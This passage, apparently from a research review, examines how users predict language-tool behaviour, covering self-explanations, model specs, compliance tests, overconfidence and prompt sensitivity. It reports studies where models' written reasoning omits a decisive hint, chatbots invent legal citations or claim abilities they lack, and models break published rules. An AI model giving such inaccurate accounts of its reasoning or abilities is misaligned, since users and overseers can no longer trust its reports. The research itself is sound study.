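A user who thinks the tool has changed may well be imagining it, because sampling produces different answers even when nothing has changed. Gemma described a random-number function correctly in 4 of its first 30 runs. A user who asked only once had about a 13 percent chance of getting the right answer, and might then have concluded that the model handled such code well.

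A large effect like the one Karvonen and colleagues found shows up after a few repetitions, but smaller ones are much harder to detect. Suppose a user suspects that adding the word "briefly" makes the tool leave prices out of its summaries, and the word really does raise the share of summaries without a price from 50 to 70 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference with a conventional statistical test at the 5 percent level, she would need roughly 93 runs with the word and 93 without. Most people will compare just one summary with one other, so they will often see a difference when there is no rule and sometimes miss a rule that exists. The 20-point effect in this example is also well below the 50 points that Karvonen and colleagues required before counting an edit as clearly effective.

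Software developers who build on a model can often turn its randomness down, but most consumer chat products do not offer the control that the writers who used Wordcraft wanted.

### Asking the tool to explain itself

A user who cannot see the rules can still ask about them. If the tenant types "Why didn't you give me a figure?", she will get a fluent reason, but Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that she should not take it for a report of what happened. A true account would have to draw on the training data, the internal numbers or the activity in the network that produced the first answer. The model has access to none of these when it writes the explanation. It runs again and predicts words that suit a request for reasons. Sarkar thinks it makes no difference if the user asks for the answer and the explanation in one prompt. He calls such texts "exoplanations"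 because they come from outside the process they appear to explain.

His main example is the New York lawyers who in 2023 filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and it replied that it was and named two legal databases where he could find it. Wordcraft's users met a milder version of the problem. Its chatbot offered to email a draft or create an online document, although it could only produce text.

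Sarkar's argument shows that an explanation need not match the mechanism, but some explanations may still match it to some degree. The same network writes both the answer and the explanation, so its training could make its explanations fit its behaviour, even though it cannot observe its own workings. The case for a match is stronger for written reasoning, because a reasoning model computes its answer from text that includes the steps it has written, which can therefore influence the result. Experiments are needed to measure how well the words fit the behaviour.

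*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, describes an influential experiment from 2023. Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with the multiple-choice options rearranged so that the correct one always had the same letter. The models then often chose that letter when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on a set of tasks. Their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

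In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested newer models, including two trained to reason in writing. They put a suggested answer in the prompt (for example, "the answer is C") and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. The models usually gave the suggested answer, often when they would have chosen another without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 percent, so someone reading the reasoning would usually have missed a decisive influence. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that such tests can overstate the problem, but still consider any notable degree of it dangerous.

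Another group looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the network did an addition, while another part worked like a lookup table for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". When the model was asked how it had found the sum, its answer described the method children learn at school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one. This is a plausible account of how people add, and a user would have no reason to doubt it.

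*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) offers a reason why a model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its answer. Developers reward the model for reaching the right answer, and that reward does not require the written steps to be the ones that led there. The evidence comes from experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut the written reasoning short or inserted errors into it and found that the answer often stayed the same.

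How much the steps matter seems to depend on the task. Some of the later studies summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. Boppana and colleagues found in 2026 that models also produce "performative" reasoning, which continues long after the answer is settled. This suggests that a user can learn more from the steps of a difficult calculation than from the reasons a tool gives for preferring one job applicant to another.

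*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence in favour of self-explanations. It tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next, which is close to what a user needs from a mental model. The researchers asked 18 models for yes-or-no judgements on short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease, along with an explanation. Other AI systems then predicted each model's judgement on a similar profile, with and without the explanation. Across 7,000 pairs of profiles, the explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

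Mayne and colleagues express the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30 percent. The models' explanations produced gains of between 11 and 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

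Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled every observer. In one test, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and its explanation was that it follows the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle sounds like the sort of rule a user wants, but a user who relied on it would have expected the model to continue both times.

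Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that models have special knowledge of themselves. They trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other just as well as the other predicted itself. The disagreement with Mayne and colleagues may arise because they tested much larger models, or because judgements on tidy profiles are easier to explain than behaviour in real conversations. Neither study had people make the predictions. Given either result, a user can sensibly treat an explanation as a guess to test. If the tool tells the tenant that it avoids legal advice, she can ask it another legal question to check.

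A model's explanation of its answer is itself sampled, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model may explain the same answer differently from one run to the next. Some experts also read too much into these explanations. Barez and colleagues used an AI model to classify 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning and estimated that about 22 percent relied on such reasoning as a true account of how a model works.

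### What developers publish

Users can now read some of the intended rules. Since 2024, OpenAI has published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Its core is a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers who build products on its models, and users. A few hard rules, such as refusing to help make a bomb, apply no matter what anyone asks. Most of the rest are defaults that users or developers can change, such as tone and length.

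Parts of the document support quite specific predictions. For example, if a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without first requiring an ethical justification. A user who gets a lecture instead can conclude that the model is not behaving as its developer intended and that it is reasonable to ask again.

The chain of command also limits what users can predict. OpenAI's test set includes a product called HaikuBot, whose developer has instructed the model to reply only with one haiku. When a user asks for three romantic haiku to choose from, the correct response under the Model Spec is a single haiku. She cannot see the developer's instruction, so the response will puzzle her even though the model has followed the published rules. The tenant would have the same problem if she had put her question to an assistant on a letting agency's website.

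*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models. Anthropic wrote it primarily for Claude and uses it in training, whereas OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a document mainly for people. The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains values and priorities, because Anthropic wants the model to apply judgement in situations that nobody foresaw. Anthropic acknowledges in its announcement that specific rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable". A reader of the constitution can expect Claude to be frank and to put safety before helpfulness when they conflict, but predicting from it how Claude will handle a particular request is harder than looking up a rule.

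Anthropic also publishes the system prompts of its own Claude apps, as xAI does for Grok. Users can read these prompts to check whether the company told the model to avoid a subject. The prompts do not cover products that other businesses build on the same models, and a published prompt goes out of date when the company revises it. OpenAI also revises its Model Spec. When it released the document into the public domain, it announced that it would no longer publish a blog post for every update, so users have to look for changes themselves.

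### How closely models follow the published rules

OpenAI aims to keep the Model Spec up to about three months ahead of its models' behavior, and gives several reasons why the models fall short of it. Training may lag behind a revision, may teach the wrong thing by accident, and cannot cover every situation. A model may also learn to give the right answers for reasons that fail in a new setting.

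Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how well OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec, using 596 short test conversations covering 225 of its clauses. Another OpenAI model scored each response from 1 to 7, and a score of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. The newer models are clearly better, although part of the gain comes from judging older models by rules written after their training. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute figures too seriously, since they did not weight the tests by importance or by how often such situations occur. The tests were also simple, everyday requests without any tricks.

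Harder tests find lower rates of compliance. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026), a paper from the company Confidential Core AI, tested the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution with four prompts each, ranging from a direct request to deliberate pressure to break the rule. GPT-4o broke the Model Spec's strict rules in 58 of 160 tests, and it broke 71 percent of those rules at least once. Claude Haiku broke the constitution's strict rules in none of 88 tests, and Claude Sonnet in 3 of 87. Part of the difference comes from the documents, because models from unrelated companies also did better on the constitution than on the Model Spec.

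The GPT-4o version in this test was sixteen months older than the edition of the Model Spec. GPT-5.5, released after that edition, still broke the Spec's strict rules in 32 percent of tests on a matched set of prompts, compared with 42 percent for GPT-4o. These rates probably overstate the problem. The researchers left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant requesting prohibited content, and models tend to obey those rules most reliably. Their method also removed the qualifications from some rules. GPT-4o's violation rate ranged from 22.5 to 42.5 percent depending on which of three AI models graded its responses, although the ranking of the tested models hardly changed.

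Much of the evidence for Claude comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Adherence*, an online summary of its method, describes an AI investigator that builds situations where the constitution calls for something different from what a generic well-behaved model would do. The investigator's transcripts are scored from −3 to +3 on 15 dimensions. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high. Such scores can show a user that a model generally keeps to its constitution, but she would need a rate for her own type of request to know how often to expect an exception.

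## Can people predict what the tool will get right?

The most direct way to test people's mental model of a tool is to have them predict what it will do and then check their predictions. For a language tool, the most useful prediction is often whether it will get a task right, because users can then decide whether to hand the task over and how carefully to check the result. Mayne and colleagues used AI systems as observers in their test of self-explanations, but several other groups have asked people to make the predictions.

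### What one answer leads people to expect

Suppose a language tool correctly tells a tenant how much notice her landlord must give before a visit. She may now trust it on deposits and perhaps on employment law, but her expectations of its recipes will hardly change. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this pattern of inference the human generalization function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), the probability a person gives to model f answering question x correctly after seeing how it answered x′.

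In an online survey, respondents read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to get it right. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey never named the model. It drew on 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two standard test collections and collected 18,972 of these before-and-after judgements.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. To find more informative pairs, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the responses as they came in and used it to choose pairs that were likely to change someone's mind. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT identified which was which 81 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a baseline that used only whether the earlier answer was correct. People's inferences therefore follow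 a pattern that depends on what the questions are about. People also give more weight to mistakes than to successes. BERT estimated that the average chance of someone revising their estimate was 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one.

### Why a better model can fit expectations worse

Vafa and colleagues use two imaginary models to show how a more capable model can give its user more wrong answers. Both models get all arithmetic right. One can do nothing else, and its user soon notices and gives it only arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Its user concludes that it is good at mathematics and gives it all three kinds of question. If she asks the same number of each, it gets two thirds of them right, while the weaker model gets every question it is given right.

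To see whether real models behave like this, they compared people's expectations with the results of eight models, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4. The score for one question is

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, b is the person's belief that it will, and α says how much a mistake costs compared with a missed opportunity. With α at 1, it makes sense to use the model whenever one is at least 50 percent sure of it. With α at 99, one should be 99 percent sure. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

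At the 50 percent threshold, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 to Alpaca's 0.466. But at the 99 percent threshold, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca came first with 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

The reversal is weak evidence for that, because it rests on a gap of 0.013, 500 sampled pairs of questions, and beliefs that BERT estimated. The scores show more clearly that people's expectations fitted the models badly. When α is that high, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model gets wrong, so a score near 0.38 means that people would have been roughly 60 percent confident in the answers that turned out to be wrong. This was true of all eight models. In one case, Llama-2 70B kept track of football players swapping positions, which raised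 respondents' confidence in it, and then failed an almost identical puzzle.

### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) suggests that people make such misjudgements because they assume AI is like a person, who can usually solve an easy problem if they can solve a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It got 82 percent right, compared with 67 percent for people, but its mistakes were unrelated to how many people had missed each problem. The 911 participants who predicted its results still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard. Their expectations fell about half as steeply with difficulty as those of 222 others who predicted another person's results, so they had partly allowed for the difference between AI and people.

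*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI system's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

This assumption can lead people to give AI the wrong work. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants repeatedly chose whether a person or the AI should attempt a problem. People solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. When the researchers gave the AI a name and a typewriter effect, 55 percent of participants settled on that policy, compared with 73 percent of a separate group who were told the AI was a black box. The groups had only 59 and 58 members, but the result fits Luger and Sellen's finding that jokes and playful replies led users of voice assistants to expect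 too much.

People also judge an AI by how human its mistakes are. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real errors by a parenting-advice chatbot that were equally useless but not equally understandable. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Forty-nine percent of the parents who saw the more understandable errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39 percent of those who saw the less understandable ones.

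A newer experiment found less sign of this. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, always either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five, but did not differ significantly between failures on easy diagrams (23 cents) and failures on hard ones (25 cents).

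Anthis and colleagues suggest that it matters whether a tool's limits match what the user expected and how clearly she can see them. A calculator is nothing like a person, but its limits are clear and people readily use it. In their experiment, a tool that failed only on the simplest diagrams may have been odd but easy to learn. The failures of a general language tool rarely follow such a simple pattern.

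### Is human difficulty a bad guide?

The people in these experiments predicted badly because they expected models to struggle with the things people find hard. The best-known evidence against that expectation comes from older models. *Bounding the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Open Text Generation* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3 on 288 prompts, mostly requests for a particular style, length or format, and collected ten answers to each. Paid annotators rated how hard they thought each style request was and how well each answer met it. The correlation between difficulty and quality was −0.15, where −1 would mean that quality always fell as difficulty rose and 0 would mean no connection. For example, GPT-3 did badly at a comic story, which annotators thought was easy to write, and well at a dystopian story, which they thought was hard.

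The weak correlation may partly reflect noisy ratings, since the annotators agreed only modestly on quality (0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-3 is also long obsolete, as are its failures, such as never writing exactly twenty words, sentences or paragraphs when asked to.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). In Universitat Politècnica de València's press release about the study, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, the researcher José Hernández-Orallo said a main concern was that models' performance does not match people's sense of how hard a task is. In a version of the release on AlphaGalileo, a research news service, Schellaert said human supervision will not solve the problem, because people rely on models too much and fail to recognise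 wrong answers.

Research on models from 2025 and 2026 gives a more mixed picture. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's university entrance exam, with error rates from hundreds of thousands of students. When models had to answer immediately, their mistakes followed the students' fairly closely. If students' error rates on two problems differed by 50 percentage points, GPT-5.1's typically differed by 37. When GPT-5.1 could reason first, its overall score rose from 9 to 93 percent and that difference shrank to 7 points. Gemini 3 Pro, with reasoning, got 99 percent right, which left very few errors to predict.

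The link between what is hard for people and what is hard for models is stronger for some kinds of task than for others. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which used puzzles about finding the best explanation, the share of models that solved a puzzle correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who did. When at least three quarters of the models failed a puzzle, people got it right only 49 percent of the time. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with 10,000 solvers of each *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzle and found correlations of 0.28 to 0.42, with GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku at the upper end. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a review of studies in which models graded pupils' short answers, found no reliable link between how much human graders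 disagreed on a question and how badly models graded it.

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers measure difficulty differently. Lu and colleagues asked people how hard a request looked, while the Korean exam and the Spelling Bee measure how many people failed. A user has only her impression, and a problem that looks easy may not be. Together, the newer results suggest that human difficulty is a usable but rough guide to what current models get wrong, and that it is less informative about a model that rarely makes mistakes.

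Longer reasoning can also cause errors that people would not expect from their experience with students. On one exam problem that 38 percent of students missed, the model GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly when it replied briefly but got the problem wrong in all five attempts when it reasoned for longer.

### The jagged frontier

In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues popularised the term "jagged technological frontier" for this uneven boundary between what AI can and cannot do. Two tasks that look equally hard may lie on opposite sides of it. In an experiment described in *Harnessing Abundance* (2026), they randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 tasks within GPT-4's abilities, such as generating ideas and dividing a market into segments, consultants with AI completed 12.2 percent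 more tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced work of over 40 percent higher quality.

The consultants also analysed a business case that required them to combine interviews with figures from a spreadsheet, which GPT-4 handled badly. Those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer, according to *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and work. Their recommendations still seemed better, so a manager reading them would have had little reason to look for the mistake.

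The consultants did not choose which tasks to do with AI, so the experiment cannot show how often they would have misjudged its abilities in their own work. It does show that well-trained professionals failed to make up for the tool's weakness on a task in their own field. Current models would probably handle that task, but models newer than GPT-4 still have uneven abilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) described leading systems as "jagged". They could answer expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks.

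*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) calculates what such unevenness costs a user who cannot see it. In this economic model, the benefit of relying on AI for a task x is

U(x) = 1 − σ²(x) ÷ q

where σ²(x) is how uncertain the AI's answer is on that task and q is how much uncertainty the user can tolerate before relying on it does more harm than good. Suppose the benefit is 0.8 on half of her tasks and −0.5 on the other half. If she uses the AI for everything, she gains 0.15 per task on average. If she could tell the tasks apart and did the bad half herself, she would gain 0.4. The difference of 0.25 is the "cost of blindness".

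If the bad tasks made up only a tenth of her work, the loss would fall to 0.05, so better models can make up for poor predictions. But q is lower when mistakes do more damage, which moves more tasks into the harmful group. A lawyer may therefore lose a lot from unevenness that someone planning a birthday party can ignore.

### How sure an answer sounds

Users who cannot predict the quality of an answer might still be able to judge it after reading it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can do this. The 301 participants read answers and explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, the probability a model's computation assigns to its answer. Chat products do not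 normally show this number.

When one answer was right and another wrong, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78 percent of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one only about 59 or 60 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50. Participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, at least on the multiple-choice questions. Part of this overestimate may come from participants expecting the tool's usual performance, since the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and GPT-3.5 got only 55 percent of its set right. That would not explain why participants had such trouble telling good answers from bad ones.

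In a second experiment the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanations. People trusted confident wording and longer explanations more. But their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was about the same with long explanations (54 percent) as with a bare statement of confidence (57 percent).

Steyvers and colleagues then selected the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People judged the answers more accurately in this subset, so matching the wording to the model's confidence could help. The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because they lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions.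 Unlike them, the tenant can ring the housing office if she doubts the answer.

### Models that fail in different places

What a user learns about one model may not apply to another, even one that performs just as well. For 22 families of models, Park and colleagues calculated whether extra reasoning mostly removed failures on the problems students found hardest (a positive score) or on easier ones (a negative score). The score went from −4 for GPT-5 to +18 for GPT-5.1, although both did very well on the exam overall. It went from −4 for Claude Sonnet 4 to +24 for its successor, Sonnet 4.5. A student who had learned which of one version's solutions to double-check could be checking the wrong ones after an update.

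*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on commonsense questions with a hidden catch, such as whether to walk to a car wash, which is no use without the car. Several weaker open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.7, tended to fail on the same questions. Claude Opus 4.7's results had the least in common with those of the other models. How natural a question sounded was almost uncorrelated with how hard it was for the models (−0.06), so a user could not have spotted the traps by looking for odd phrasing.

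Nothing on the screen shows these differences, and when a product switches between models, as ChatGPT has, a user cannot know which model's weaknesses to expect.

### Asking the tool whether it will succeed

She could also ask the tool to predict whether it will succeed. Its explanations of past answers are unreliable, but a forecast is easier to check, and several studies have compared models' forecasts with their results. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 programming tasks, then had them try. All of them overestimated their success. Most could predict to some extent which tasks they would fail, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Anthropic's Claude models were the exception, and each more capable one was also less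 overconfident than the last.

Barkan and colleagues then offered the models a series of nine paid jobs, chosen so that each model could do about half of them. A model earned a dollar if it succeeded and lost one if it failed, and it saw the results of its earlier jobs before deciding on the next. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the jobs by the fifth offer and made a profit. GPT-4.1 went on accepting almost as many as before and roughly broke even. The models' choices made sense given their estimates of their own chances of success, but those estimates were too high, and no model fully corrected them.

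The researchers switched off written reasoning in these two experiments, because a reasoning model might otherwise solve the task before "predicting" whether it could. Models also forecast poorly in more recent work on other subjects. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam. They recognised the very hardest, but otherwise their ratings had little to do with whether they succeeded. Misleading information in a question lowered their performance most on the tasks they had rated easy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites 2024 research in which models' stated confidence was mostly between 80 and 100 percent, whether they were right or wrong.

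People who know a subject may predict a model's accuracy better than the model can. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the results of scientific experiments. Their accuracy fell on the questions that human experts had rated as difficult, but it did not follow the models' own confidence. Users also cannot simply ask a model to supply the human judgement. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models were poor at estimating which questions students find hard, and that larger models agreed more with one another without matching the students any better.

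Forecasts matter most on long jobs, where a user may wait an hour before finding out that the tool has failed. In their last experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models software repairs that could take up to 70 steps, and asked them after each step how likely they were to succeed. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident, including Sonnet 4.5, which could reason in writing. A programmer who checked on one of the Sonnet models halfway through would have received a more optimistic and, on average, less accurate forecast than at the start.

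## How much does the wording of a prompt change the answer?

In the studies of prediction, people judged how a tool would answer one fixed wording of each question. In ordinary use, people word the same question in many ways, and a different wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Prompt sensitivity is how much answers change when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning. Rewording is also the easiest thing to try after a bad answer. If it often changes the answer for no visible reason, a user may learn rules about phrasing that do not exist. A failure probably has another cause if rewording rarely changes the answer.

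### Early findings

Researchers ran into the problem when they began putting worked examples into prompts, as Google did in Wordcraft. In 2022 Yao Lu and colleagues found that a model's results could depend on the order of those examples. Sclar and colleagues then changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest resulting swing in accuracy as 76 percentage points. That is a maximum, so it does not show how much such changes usually matter. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) cites a much smaller effect for GPT-4, whose accuracy fell by about 2.8 percent when researchers reordered the answer options.

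### Why a small change can matter

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of prompt sensitivity. A language model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and recomputes the list in each of its layers. The last list determines the probability of every possible next word. Liu and Chu treat the rest of the network after any given layer as a function that takes the hidden state at that layer and returns the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next word. The function is continuous, so two prompts with nearly identical hidden states must get nearly identical probabilities.

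Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts that mean the same thing. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved function by a straight line near one point, gives

change in log p ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

where g is the gradient, a list showing how strongly log p responds to a small change in each number of the hidden state. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about products of this kind, then sets a limit:

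|change in log p| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The double bars stand for the length of a list treated as a vector, so the limit is the steepness of the function multiplied by the distance between the two prompts inside the network.

If the limit is 0.1, rewording can multiply or divide the probability of the correct word by at most e^0.1, about 1.1, so a probability of 60 percent could fall no lower than about 54 percent. If the limit is 3, the factor is about 20, and 60 percent could fall to about 3 percent.

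Some networks pull similar inputs together. Liu and Chu trained ResNet, an image classifier, to sort photographs into ten classes. Pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of its layers, and the network classified better when they did. Liu and Chu also gave small language models the same questions in 12 different templates, the standard phrases that surround a question. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between two versions of a prompt grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank but never reached zero, and the limit on how much the answers could differ rose. The network thus moved apart two phrasings that a person would treat as the same, and its answers did not have to match.

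A plausible reason that wording changes the answer is that a model trained to continue text has to distinguish phrasings. "Would you be so kind as to calculate" and "Given: apple_price = 3" usually come before different kinds of text, even when the sum is the same.

A high limit allows a large change in the answer but does not cause one. Liu and Chu therefore forced the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer, and sensitivity consistently fell. This confirms that the effect passes through the hidden states, but not why they diverge. Within each family of models, those with a higher average limit also did worse on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

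The formula is less reliable, because its Taylor approximation holds only when the two states are close, and a distance of 70 probably doesn't count as close. The distances also can't be compared directly with the image classifier's, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, which caps any distance at 2. A distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors, so part of the growth may reflect longer vectors in later layers. None of the 11 language models had more than 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), while the largest models have hundreds of billions or more.

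Liu and Chu also found that typing errors moved the hidden state most, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, while replacing words with synonyms moved it least. In a larger model, such shifts do not necessarily change the answer. In research that Alkaeed cites, GPT-4 kept its score of 0.84 out of 1 on clinical questions when the researchers introduced three wrong characters.

### Counting the answers that flip

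*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) measures how often rewording a problem changes whether a model answers it correctly. Its system, BenchDrift, uses one language model to write new versions of a test problem and another to discard any version whose correct answer has changed. The model under test answers the original and the remaining versions, and a further model marks its answers. Some versions change only the style, for example by making the request more polite, and others replace names. BenchDrift also retells problems from the point of view of a chef or a farmer, splits them into a series of questions, or rewrites them as a small program. The researchers set randomness to its minimum to avoid mistaking variation between repeated runs for an effect of wording.

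Drift is a change in correctness between the original and a rewording. Positive drift is the share of problems that the model gets wrong as originally worded but right in at least one other version. Negative drift is the share that it gets right at first but wrong in at least one other version. Best accuracy counts a problem as solved if the model gets any version right, and worst accuracy counts it only if the model gets every version right. It follows that

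best accuracy = reported accuracy + positive drift

worst accuracy = reported accuracy − negative drift

Phi-4, a Microsoft model, solved 467 of 500 grade-school maths problems (93.4 percent) in their original wording. It got 276 of those wrong in at least one rewording, so it solved 191 of the 500 (38.2 percent) in every version. Of the 33 problems it first got wrong, it solved 29 in another version, so it solved 99.2 percent in at least one version. Averaged over eight models and three tests, the gap between the share solved in at least one version and the share solved in every version was 74.7 points.

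Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores are the most sensitive to wording. This is partly because a model that starts at 93 percent has many more right answers to lose than wrong answers to correct.

The worst accuracy is also easy to misread, because it falls as the number of rewordings grows. BenchDrift kept about 20 per problem on average, though fewer for these maths problems than for multiple-choice questions. If a model had an independent 4 percent chance of failing each of 20 rewordings, it would have about a 44 percent chance (0.96^20) of getting them all right, so about 56 percent of its answers would break at least once. Such a model would solve 96 percent of reworded problems but could look almost as fragile as Phi-4, which lost 59 percent of its right answers this way. Real failures probably cluster on a few difficult problems, in which case the average failure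 rate would have to be above 4 percent to break as many answers.

Thakur and colleagues drew one rewording per problem at random and found that it changed the result for roughly one problem in five. That was about 30 percent of the problems where at least one rewording changed the result. Across all the models and tests, adding white space turned 11.7 percent of right answers wrong, while splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions did so for 48.9 percent. These rates include weak models such as Mistral-7B, which got 9 percent of the harder maths problems right before any rewording. The most damaging kinds of rewording were largely the same across models, so a user could apply some of what she learned from one tool to another.

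Some of the wrong answers may be due to faulty rewording of the problems. One problem gives the thickness of the first two of four books, describes the other two by comparison, and asks for the total, which is 188 millimetres. Phi-4 answered correctly when the problem was worded politely and when it was set in an artist's studio. When the problem was reworded as a series of questions, Phi-4 replied that there was insufficient information. The shortened version that Thakur and colleagues print contains only questions and no measurements. If the full version also left out the measurements, Phi-4 was right, and the checking model had wrongly approved a rewording that changed the problem.

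No person checked the rewordings or the marking. When the researchers had Qwen3-30B do the writing, checking and marking, average negative drift fell from 45.9 to 34.0 percent. So about a quarter of the measured effect depended on which models did the testing, although the ranking of the tested models barely changed.

### Stricter rewordings

Faghih and colleagues kept closer to plain paraphrase. They had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from four tests, removed near-copies, and discarded any version that failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. People who compared about 1,250 pairs of questions agreed with those checks in 92 to 98 percent of cases. Both studies included three of the same models, tested on the same collection of grade-school maths problems. The table shows how many problems each model got right in the original wording, and how many had a different result in at least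 one version.

| Model | Right at first, Faghih and colleagues | Result changed, Faghih and colleagues | Right at first, Thakur and colleagues | Result changed, Thakur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 28% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 22% | 88% | 71% |
| Qwen3 8B | 93% | 21% | 48% | 84% |

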